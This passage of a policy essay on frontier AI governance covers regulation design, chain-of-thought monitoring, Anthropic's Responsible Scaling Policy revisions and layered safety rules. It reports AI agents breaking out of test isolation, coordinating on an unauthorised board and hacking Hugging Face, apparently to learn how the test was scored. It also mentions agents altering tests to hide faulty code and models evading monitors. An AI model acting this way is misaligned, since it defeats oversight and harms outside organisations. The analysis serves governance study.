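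Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the rules to companies instead. A law might cover any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. It would still cover a company that switched from pre-training to reinforcement learning or to a method not yet invented. The rules could also address risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way because those firms' products also change quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) extends coverage to every model the company develops, including those it keeps for itself.

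Spending is also a proxy, so a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply would escape a company-based law just as it would escape a compute threshold. In SB 53, California's legislators found that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. SB 53 is already partly company-based, because its most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that total, so a company can't avoid the duties by dividing itself up. But a laboratory with $10 billion from investors and nothing to sell could train the most capable model in the world without meeting the revenue test, whereas a spending test would include it.

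Rules that cover companies will probably last longer than rules that count the computing used for each model, because the leading firms change less often than their training methods do. Company-level rules are least useful against unmonitored firms that make cheap copies of existing models.

### Safeguards that depend on readable reasoning

Reasoning models work through problems in writing, which developers can read. If a coding agent writes that it will change a test so that its faulty program appears to work, a monitor, usually another AI model, can flag the plan or stop the agent. A developer's promise to monitor the written reasoning of every agent with access to its internal systems would be a prescriptive standard, and an inspector could check compliance from the logs.

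Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model does its difficult thinking in words that people can follow, and if those words reflect what it goes on to do. Developers adopted written reasoning mainly because it produced better answers, and the safety benefit was incidental. In July 2025 a large group of researchers, including some from the leading AI companies, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this benefit might not last. A developer's training choices can make the text less informative, and later designs may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The group advised developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect monitoring.

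In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra. By November, according to Uuk, the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

A monitor that catches less misconduct than it used to can still be well worth having, but a promise to monitor doesn't reveal the decline. Suppose a developer plants 100 attempts at sabotage in its tests, and the monitor catches 95 with one model and 70 with the next. The monitor read every word both times, so the developer kept its promise equally well, even though the number of missed attempts rose from 5 to 30. If a later model wrote no readable reasoning at all, the promise would no longer apply to anything.

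The developer could promise a result instead, such as catching at least 90 of every 100 planted sabotage attempts by any method. If it caught only 70, it would have to add another safeguard. Like any performance test, this one may not reflect real use, because a model may behave differently when the sabotage is real. Alternatively, the developer could promise to avoid training methods that make reasoning unreadable. That would preserve readable reasoning as a safeguard, but it could rule out cheaper or better methods that competitors who made no such promise would be free to use. The restriction may be worthwhile until somebody finds another way to see what a model is planning.

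Some legal duties depend on good monitoring without mentioning it. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days of discovering them, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer with poor monitoring will discover fewer of these incidents and so report fewer, without breaking the law. If reports to the state fell from ten a year to two, officials would have trouble telling whether the models had become safer.

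### Duties that begin at release

Product safety rules often apply from the moment a company puts something on the market. That works for products like toasters, which can't harm the public before they leave the factory. Rules that require a developer to test an AI model before release similarly assume that most of the danger comes from what customers and other outsiders do with it. But an AI agent with internet access can cause harm outside the company while the developer is still testing it.

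In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Early coverage, such as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), described a single agent powered by two OpenAI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that OpenAI had been running a test of hacking ability with about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

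OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

A duty to test for hacking ability before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the harm happened during such a test. Safety frameworks can have the same gap. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development only for those with "Critical" capability. A developer learns a model's level only by testing it, so the model may need the stronger safeguards before anyone knows it. Axios reported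 in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack.

SB 53 partly covers the internal use of AI models. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, but the law applies to developers from the start of a large training run. The largest developers must cover internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so the public learns much less about a model that a company uses only internally.

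SB 53 may not require a developer to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face as a "critical safety incident". Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or the kind of harm that follows from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as one of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category, deceiving the developer to get around its controls, could fit agents using an unauthorised message board. That would depend on whether they had deceived OpenAI and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer and a state official could easily disagree about both.

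The EU AI Act has a wider gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On that wording, a model that a company has only tested is outside these rules even if the test harms somebody in Europe. The exclusion doesn't apply if the company already sells the model there. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which should be useful for a model intended for European customers but less so for one the developer plans to keep to itself.

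The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, asking providers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The definition has not stopped officials from asking questions, though a company that resisted might test its scope.

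It is also becoming harder to say when a model was released. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to vetted partners so that defenders would have time to prepare. Under SB 53, this would count as deployment if the partners mainly used the model to find flaws in their own software, but not if they were mainly evaluating it. A bank that runs a new model on its systems for four months and reports to the developer every week is arguably doing both, and a developer that wants to delay its transparency report has a reason to call the bank a tester.

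A law could instead impose some duties when a developer first lets a model run code, use a network or direct other agents. That would cover the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but also thousands of harmless experiments a day, so these duties would have to be light, perhaps a check that the agents are isolated. Drafters would also have to decide what the developer should check. Caputo points out that the EU Act regulates "models", while much of the risk may now come from agents and larger systems built from them. Checking one OpenAI agent on its own would have revealed little about what 700 of them might do together.

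## What happened to each kind of commitment in AI developers' frameworks

Developers' safety commitments face the same changes in technology as the laws do. Anthropic's are the easiest to trace because all nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy are public. Most of the changes came in version 2.0 (October 2024), which made the policy less specific, and version 3.0 (February 2026), which rewrote it completely.

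A company may revise a commitment because the wording no longer fits the technology, because nobody can measure whether a model has reached the threshold, or because keeping the commitment now puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that haven't made one. The last column of the table sorts Anthropic's reasons into these three categories where they fit. These are Anthropic's own explanations, and any company would rather cite the first two reasons than the third.

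| Commitment | Kind | What happened to it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Prescriptive | Reworded in 2.0 (six months), replaced in 3.0 | Three months made teams rush |
| Set tests to give warning a factor of six before the danger level | Prescriptive | Dropped in 2.0 | Could not be measured |
| Adopt a list of named security controls | Prescriptive | Replaced in 2.0 by broader criteria | Technology could outrun the wording |
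| Protect model weights from a stated class of attacker | Performance-based | Kept for current models, with more exceptions from 2.2 | The excluded attackers added little risk |
| Have expert testers try and fail to get catastrophic help from the model | Performance-based | Reworded in 2.0 | Technology could outrun the wording |
| Define the next safety level before training models that need the current one | Management requirement | Dropped in 2.1 | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels |
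| Strengthen safeguards once AI greatly speeds up AI research | Capability threshold | Added in 2.0, reworded in 2.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 | Hard to define and measure |
| Pause if the safeguards are not ready | Consequence of missing a standard | Replaced in 3.0 by narrower promises | Competition |
| Publish Risk Reports every three to six months | Management requirement | Added in 3.0, kept with adjustments | None needed |

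Anthropic changed all three prescriptive commitments in its first revision, thirteen months after making them. The two performance-based ones are still recognisable in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The pledge to pause stated what the company would do if it missed its own standard. It fits neither group, since it names no safeguard and no level of safety.

### When to test a model

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles even if the developer buys no more chips. Anthropic also aimed to design its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model just short of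 the warning level at one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, which would put it at about two thirds of the dangerous level.

To use this margin, Anthropic had to predict what a model could do with six times as much effective compute. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. Version 2.0 replaced the figure with informal forecasts.

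Anthropic admitted three other shortfalls at the same time. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed its autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

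This episode supports arguments both for and against flexibility. The three-month deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods, and a hurried test can miss more than a late one. But without a deadline, Anthropic could not have determined that it was three days late. The policy's exact wording allowed it to find these shortfalls and disclose them to the public.

The deadline existed because effective compute didn't capture improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains that the company had no metric for these, so it counted months instead. Version 3.0 has no effective-compute trigger, but it keeps the cruder calendar approach by requiring a report on the company's models every three to six months. A fixed interval can't go out of date, but it doesn't adjust to how fast the hazard grows. If the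 length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six.

### A list of controls and a class of attacker

Version 1.0 stated its security commitment for the next generation of models in two ways. An appendix listed a full set of security measures, and the main text gave their intended result, which was that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the model weights and states could not do so without significant expense.

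In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic kept the required result but replaced the detailed measures with general criteria, so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. It published its plans for specific controls separately and called them non-binding. These controls included approval by more than one person for access to the weights, decoy weights to trap intruders, and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. This is the clearest case in the record of a performance-based commitment replacing a prescriptive one. The change also made compliance harder to check. An auditor can confirm that a company sweeps its offices but, unless a criminal gang has already stolen the weights, can only judge whether one could.

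The standard then covered fewer kinds of attacker. By version 2.2, it excluded state programs that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Version 2.2 also excluded employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a way around the safeguards would make this possible more easily than theft of the weights would. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

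That reasoning is plausible for this particular threat. The timing is less reassuring, because the exception took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied the standard to a model. Outsiders can at least see exactly what changed. If the policy had promised only "strong security", Anthropic could have stopped defending against these employees without changing the text.

The promise about expert testers changed in a similar way. In version 1.0, Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours on attempts in each subject. By version 2.2 it had declined to set the hours or a pass mark, saying that the right figure depends on how well it monitors users and how quickly it repairs weaknesses. The required result stayed much the same, and Anthropic says this standard led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask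 and what the model answers. This partly supports the claim that requiring a result encourages better methods, though version 1.0 had already called for classifiers "or similar technologies".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) again names specific safeguards. In it, the company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, access controls, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protection is at least as strong. The company thus found a list workable for safeguards it already had, and called such lists "overly rigid" only for abilities that models did not yet have.

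### Thresholds that would not stay put

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework had one very precise capability threshold. A model would need stronger safeguards if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. The test was clear but stood in for the wrong danger, and Anthropic demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2.0 after deciding that a model with these abilities would not need the stronger safeguards.

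Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, because rapid progress could leave the company unable to evaluate new dangers in time. Version 2.1 split this threshold in two. The lower one was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in progress, which the company tried to express as a number. It estimated that computing used for training had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after pre-training added a factor of about 3. These multiply to about 35 a year, so two years of progress in one would mean a factor of 35 squared, or roughly 1,000.

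In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's framework replaced the lower threshold with one based on how heavily people rely on an AI system and what it could sabotage. The higher threshold became the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

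Readers soon asked whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* specified progress. The two can differ greatly, because doubling researchers' productivity does not double their discoveries if they are all waiting for the same chips. Version 3.4 (2026) then addressed the case where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down.

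Suppose that AI normally advances by a factor of 9 in effective compute each year. Doubling the rate means two such years in one, a factor of 81. Now suppose that chips run short and progress without AI's help would fall to a factor of 3, but help from AI brings it back up to 9. AI has then doubled the rate there would have been without it. This does not meet the threshold in version 3.4, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explains that the threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady rate gives less cause to expect. The company also wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

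A separate test would be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This test is easier to picture, but the safeguards would be late by the time models met it. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier and more measurable thresholds might be sensible.

Anthropic had a different problem in biology. Its models came to pass most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that a model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the result was still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

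A list of thresholds can also leave out a danger. Version 2.2 listed cyberattacks among the abilities that needed further study but set no fixed threshold for them. The four thresholds in version 3.4 cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None covers hacking, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used in the summer's break-ins.

### The pledge to pause

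In 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic would stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The company would also manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

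Anthropic anticipated the argument that would later undo the original text. A footnote in version 1.0 covered how to judge a model's risk when other companies' models were just as dangerous. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic ruled out using those models as an excuse to loosen its restrictions. It allowed loosening them only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

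By version 2.2, a different footnote had almost reversed this. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. The changelog, which describes only the most notable changes, doesn't mention this footnote, so anyone relying on the changelog would have missed the first sign that the pledge depended on what competitors did.

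Version 2.2 also added steps for the company to take before it stopped. If it could not meet the required standard immediately, it could adopt temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. These steps made the pledge more practical, since few problems require stopping everything.

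Anthropic withdrew the general pledge in version 3.0, citing a "collective action problem". If one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the careless developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The pledge's wording still applied, because a promise to stop when safeguards aren't ready covers any model, however a developer builds it. Measurement was part of the problem, since the ambiguous biology results left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states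 was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. But a company that can't meet a requirement can still stop, which was the purpose of the pledge, and the case against stopping depended on what competitors would do.

Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay, both for models that cross the automated-research threshold. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if its protections are worse than those of competitors that have such a model or are close to having one, and it has strong evidence that all of these competitors can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

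Suppose Anthropic and two other developers are about to build such a model, and one of the others has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors don't all have good protections. This is the race people worried about in 2023. Anthropic may still choose to stop, as the policy has made clear since version 3.1. That freedom is useful if the people in charge are cautious, but outsiders can't make the company use it.

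### What replaced it

Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety, which resembles a safety case, instead of following fixed lists of safeguards. It separately promises to pursue certain plans whatever its competitors do. Some of these plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public targets that it will grade itself against, rather than hard commitments. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of these goals. One was to launch research projects on ambitious forms of security, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

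The requirements for Risk Reports are firmer. Each report must describe the dangers Anthropic has considered, the evidence about its models, and the safeguards and how well they work, and must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on changes to the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to approve other reports.

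Some of these duties bind the company rather loosely. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard and still comply by explaining why, though the explanation would be public.

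Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Any rewording of that threshold therefore changes when outsiders must see the full report. When Anthropic ruled in version 3.4 that a steady rate of progress does not count as crossing the threshold, it also narrowed the conditions for this review, whatever its purpose. The yearly outside check on the policy as a whole covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

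The later revisions tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to order an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report, which it was already doing. It also lets the company show the full report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. That still leaves many potential critics, but the company chooses which employees see the full report.

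### The dispute over flexibility

Well before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, critics complained that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was becoming too loose. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' frameworks, called version 2.0 (2024) a step backwards because it replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions. SaferAI thought this made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account. Version 2.0 still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable, but the objection was that "acceptable" would now depend mostly on Anthropic's judgment.

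The February 2026 revision drew a stronger reaction because it changed the central promise. Transformer's headline was "The end of voluntary pauses". ARI complained that all three leading developers had weakened their commitments.

Anthropic defends the change partly as a matter of honesty. It points out it could have kept the old structure and defined the undeveloped higher levels so weakly that compliance would be easy. Instead, it admitted the problem before reaching those levels. A promise that a company privately expects to break can do more harm than no promise, since governments and the public may rely on it. Anthropic also says the old policy achieved a good deal. The company put its stronger safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

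The argument about competitors is harder to assess. Suppose five developers each create an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total chance is about 4.9 percent, and it falls to about 3.9 percent if one developer stops and nothing else changes. Each developer can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, but if all five continue for that reason, the total stays at about 4.9 percent.

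Anthropic goes further and expects the world to become less safe if a careful developer stops. In the example, stopping would be a mistake if the other four then became more reckless and raised their risk from 1 percent to 1.3 percent each, bringing the total to about 5.1 percent. That could happen if the careful developer's research was making everyone safer, or if its example was restraining the others. But it might not happen, and a developer that earns money from its models has a strong interest in believing that it would. Neither side can cite a pause by a leading developer under these pledges that would show which is right.

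Critics have better evidence on accountability. Under version 1.0, an outsider with access to the company's records could have checked whether the company had tested on time and stopped when its own conditions required. Under version 3.0, the outsider would have to judge whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Outside review would answer much of the criticism, but it is only a recommendation and doesn't yet bind anyone.

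### Which wording could have helped

A commitment to a result can still apply when technology changes in ways its wording didn't anticipate. Anthropic removed its list of security controls from the policy after thirteen months, but every rewrite kept the requirement to keep out a certain class of attacker, though in a narrower form. Committing to a result is probably also better for security, if the people applying the commitment are competent, because attackers change their methods to get around known controls.

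Stating a required result doesn't help when nobody can measure whether a model has crossed the threshold. The most useful part of Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. It took the second course when its biology tests became ambiguous. If someone had first had to prove that the model was dangerous, the same results would have left the weaker safeguards in place.

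Under this approach, some harmless models will get expensive safeguards, and more will as tests become less able to rule out danger. A developer will accept an unneeded classifier that slightly inconveniences a few biologists, but it will be much less willing to accept an unneeded six-month halt.

The pledge to pause would have failed whether it was prescriptive or performance-based. A rule to stop for ninety days is prescriptive, and a rule to stop until the risk is below a stated level is performance-based, but both leave the company idle while its competitors carry on. Suppose that a pause costs a developer $1 billion a month if its competitors keep going and $200 million a month if they stop too, and that breaking its promise would cost it $2 billion in lost trust. Pausing alone for six months would cost $6 billion, so a developer that cares only about money will break its promise. If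 everyone has to stop, the pause would cost $1.2 billion, so the developer will keep its promise.

In this example, a developer keeps the promise only if competitors face the same duty or if breaking it becomes harder. Anthropic's promises that depend on competitors are a reasonable attempt to meet the first condition without a law, but they require reliable information about what rival companies are building and how well they protect it, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough. The barrier to breaking the pledge was weak from the start, because the board could change the policy after consulting the trust. If the trust had been able to veto changes, the company could not have broken the pledge on its own.

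### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. It would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if the rating was high or below. The April 2025 revision kept only the high and critical levels and moved persuasion from the framework to other policies.

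That revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are more definite than those in Anthropic's footnote, but they would still allow two developers to lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly ahead of the other.

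OpenAI's promise to rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face attack had a different cause. The rules were worded around release, and the technology had changed in ways that wording didn't cover. A company can fix that on its own, and public embarrassment gives it a commercial reason to.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" similar to Anthropic's thresholds. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, which was Anthropic's approach with a different number. In February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each threshold. It also described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic made almost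 the same distinction between its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

By May 2025, all three companies had written competitors' behaviour into their frameworks as a reason to do less. As evidence that competition weakens voluntary promises, this is closer to one observation than to three, because the companies face the same market and read one another's policies. Once one of them had such a clause, the others had less reason to go without.

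The Anthropic record is a small sample for the same reason. All three prescriptive commitments in the table changed in a single revision, which may reflect one decision in favour of flexibility more than three separate failures. Risk Reports have existed only since February 2026, so their survival so far is little evidence of whether management requirements last. The policy never required a long halt, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its original pledge.

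## Fixed goals with replaceable methods

In 2024, Anthropic dropped its list of security controls but kept its promise to stop a certain class of attacker from stealing its models. A drafter can plan for such changes by putting the goal in a text that is hard to amend and the methods in one that is easy to amend. Supporters of this layered approach want to replace outdated methods without renegotiating the goal each time.

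Suppose a law requires public swimming pools to keep their water from making swimmers ill. Only the legislature can change this goal. The health department publishes an acceptable solution, such as a chlorine level and a pumping rate, and a pool that follows it complies without further proof. An equivalence clause allows ultraviolet lamps instead if the owner shows that they kill at least as many germs. Every three years the department reviews outbreaks and new research and revises the published method.

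The equivalence clause and the review correct different errors. The clause lets a pool use a better lamp before the department adds it to the list. But if a germ becomes resistant to chlorine, a pool that keeps to the published level still complies, even if its swimmers fall ill. Because the clause is optional, only a revision can remove a method that has stopped working. England did not make such a revision until after the Grenfell Tower fire.

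### Small aircraft

Part 23 of the American aviation rules covers aircraft with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to divide them by weight and engine type, which for a long time were good guides to an aircraft's performance and complexity. Manufacturers then built light aircraft with very high performance. According to the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), the agency responded with stricter requirements, many based on the rules for larger aircraft, and some of these ended up applying to simple aircraft as well. An advisory committee found that manufacturers thought they could reduce the business risk of certification only by avoiding novel designs.

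Congress ordered a rewrite in 2013, and the new rules took effect in August 2017. They mostly state results. For example, according to GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), one regulation replaced 32 on the design and placement of instruments. It broadly requires instrument markings to be conspicuous and show their function. FAA's *Accepted means of compliance* (2016) requires every applicant to meet the rules by a method the agency has accepted, which may be an industry standard. ASTM International, a private standards body, writes such standards through a committee of manufacturers, aviation experts and regulators from around the world. An applicant can also propose its own method or use the old prescriptive rules, which the agency kept as an accepted way to comply.

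The FAA kept the required level of safety the same, except for icing and loss of control, where it raised it. It forecast $27.8 million in benefits and $3.9 million in costs, in 2015 dollars. About $17.9 million of the benefits were for safety, which the agency linked to its new requirements on stalls and icing. Most of the expected benefits therefore came from stricter goals rather than from the freedom to choose methods.

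GAO found in 2020 that FAA had been slow to approve new methods, even though the methods were meant to be easy to replace. ASTM could update its standards quickly, but FAA had to accept each update before it became an approved method. After accepting the first set in 2018, FAA neither accepted nor rejected any more until September 2020, while ASTM issued four updates. FAA had moved the employee who coordinated the reviews to other work, and budget concerns kept it from sending all the relevant staff to ASTM's meetings. One applicant said it waited two years for full approval of its own method. In September 2020, FAA accepted 35 new and revised standards at once, according to AIN's *FAA Accepts Second Set Part 23 Consensus Standards* (2020).

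FAA staff also found it hard to judge designs against broad goals. No document showed which detailed ASTM standards met which regulation, so several applicants had to work this out themselves. Staff at one office told GAO that an applicant had produced ten times as much documentation as the old rules would have required. Some staff and companies checked designs against the old rules in case they had missed something. By July 2020, FAA had approved 11 modifications to existing aircraft under the new rules, but no new aircraft.

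The old rules still fill gaps in the new system. One of ASTM's 2025 standards contains no method for showing that a seaplane is buoyant enough, so the FAA lets applicants use three sections of the old rules. Regulators of frontier AI would have no older rules to use while they decided whether to accept a new method.

FAA has since fixed many of these problems. GAO now lists all seven of its recommendations as implemented, the last after FAA supplied evidence in April 2026. A standard the agency accepted in 2022 links each regulation to the methods that meet it. FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024) announced a further update, and another followed in May 2025.

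In March 2025 the FAA reported that approvals were getting faster and that it had issued no exemptions or special conditions for aircraft under the new rules. A rule that names no method leaves designers with little to be exempt from, so the lack of exemptions is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of the work that went into exemptions and special conditions now goes into deciding whether to accept a method. The FAA also said that comparing the safety of these aircraft with that of older ones would probably take quite some time because so few were in service. So far, Part 23 shows that a layered rule can admit new designs without amendment, but not that those designs are as safe as older ones.

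### Reviews that were promised and reviews that happened

Layered standards depend on somebody reviewing the methods, and agencies often promise reviews that they don't carry out. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment. It found five programmes that had committed in advance to reconsider a policy and also made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for doing so.

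Six of the other initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of those reviews had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence about them, while others collected evidence but left the rules unchanged. The American car safety regulator, for example, studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used those studies to adjust a rule.

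The list of 32 also included one-off exercises and general orders from presidents, so the five that met the test don't give a success rate for scheduled reviews. The search was informal and covered only the United States. But the five programmes had some things in common that a drafter could copy.

The most developed of the five programmes limits common air pollutants. Congress required the EPA to review each limit every five years. The agency's research staff summarise the evidence, a committee of outside scientists checks the summary, and policy officials decide whether to change the limit. The agency often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after somebody sued, but it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others.

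These reviews also improved the measurement the agency used as a proxy for health risk. The agency first measured all particles suspended in the air because the concern was visible black smoke. When studies linked illness more strongly to small particles, it changed the limit to cover particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues doubt that this would have happened as readily without scheduled reviews. A known review date also gives scientists and their funders more reason to study the question than a rule that looks permanent.

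In the programmes on air pollution, aircraft and drugs, the push for review came from outside the agency. All five programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. AI developers' reviews of their own frameworks usually have neither feature, because the company itself sets the schedule, studies the evidence and rewrites the policy.

### Principles first and rules later

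A drafter who doesn't yet know which methods to list can start with the goal alone. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly this for frontier AI. Governments would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as making their systems safe and secure, and make the requirements more specific over time. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise.

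They don't expect every requirement to become specific at the same speed. They consider nine safety practices separately, including testing models, protecting their weights and reporting vulnerabilities, and think some requirements could be specific from the start. Anthropic's later experience fits this, since it went back to naming safeguards once it had them in place.

Schuett and colleagues base this proposal on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might want more rules from the outset.

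The most doubtful assumption is that regulators with limited expertise are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This could be true if regulators can compare several developers. Someone who couldn't design a good security system might still notice that one company's is much weaker than the others'. But American meat inspectors and New Zealand's councils struggled to judge the plans and walls they reviewed.

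It therefore matters a great deal whether the experts arrive before the principles take effect. If they do, they can question how developers use the freedom they have. If they arrive three years later, nobody can enforce the principles until then. ARI also wants examiners from the start, so the two camps agree on this point despite their different labels.

### The European code

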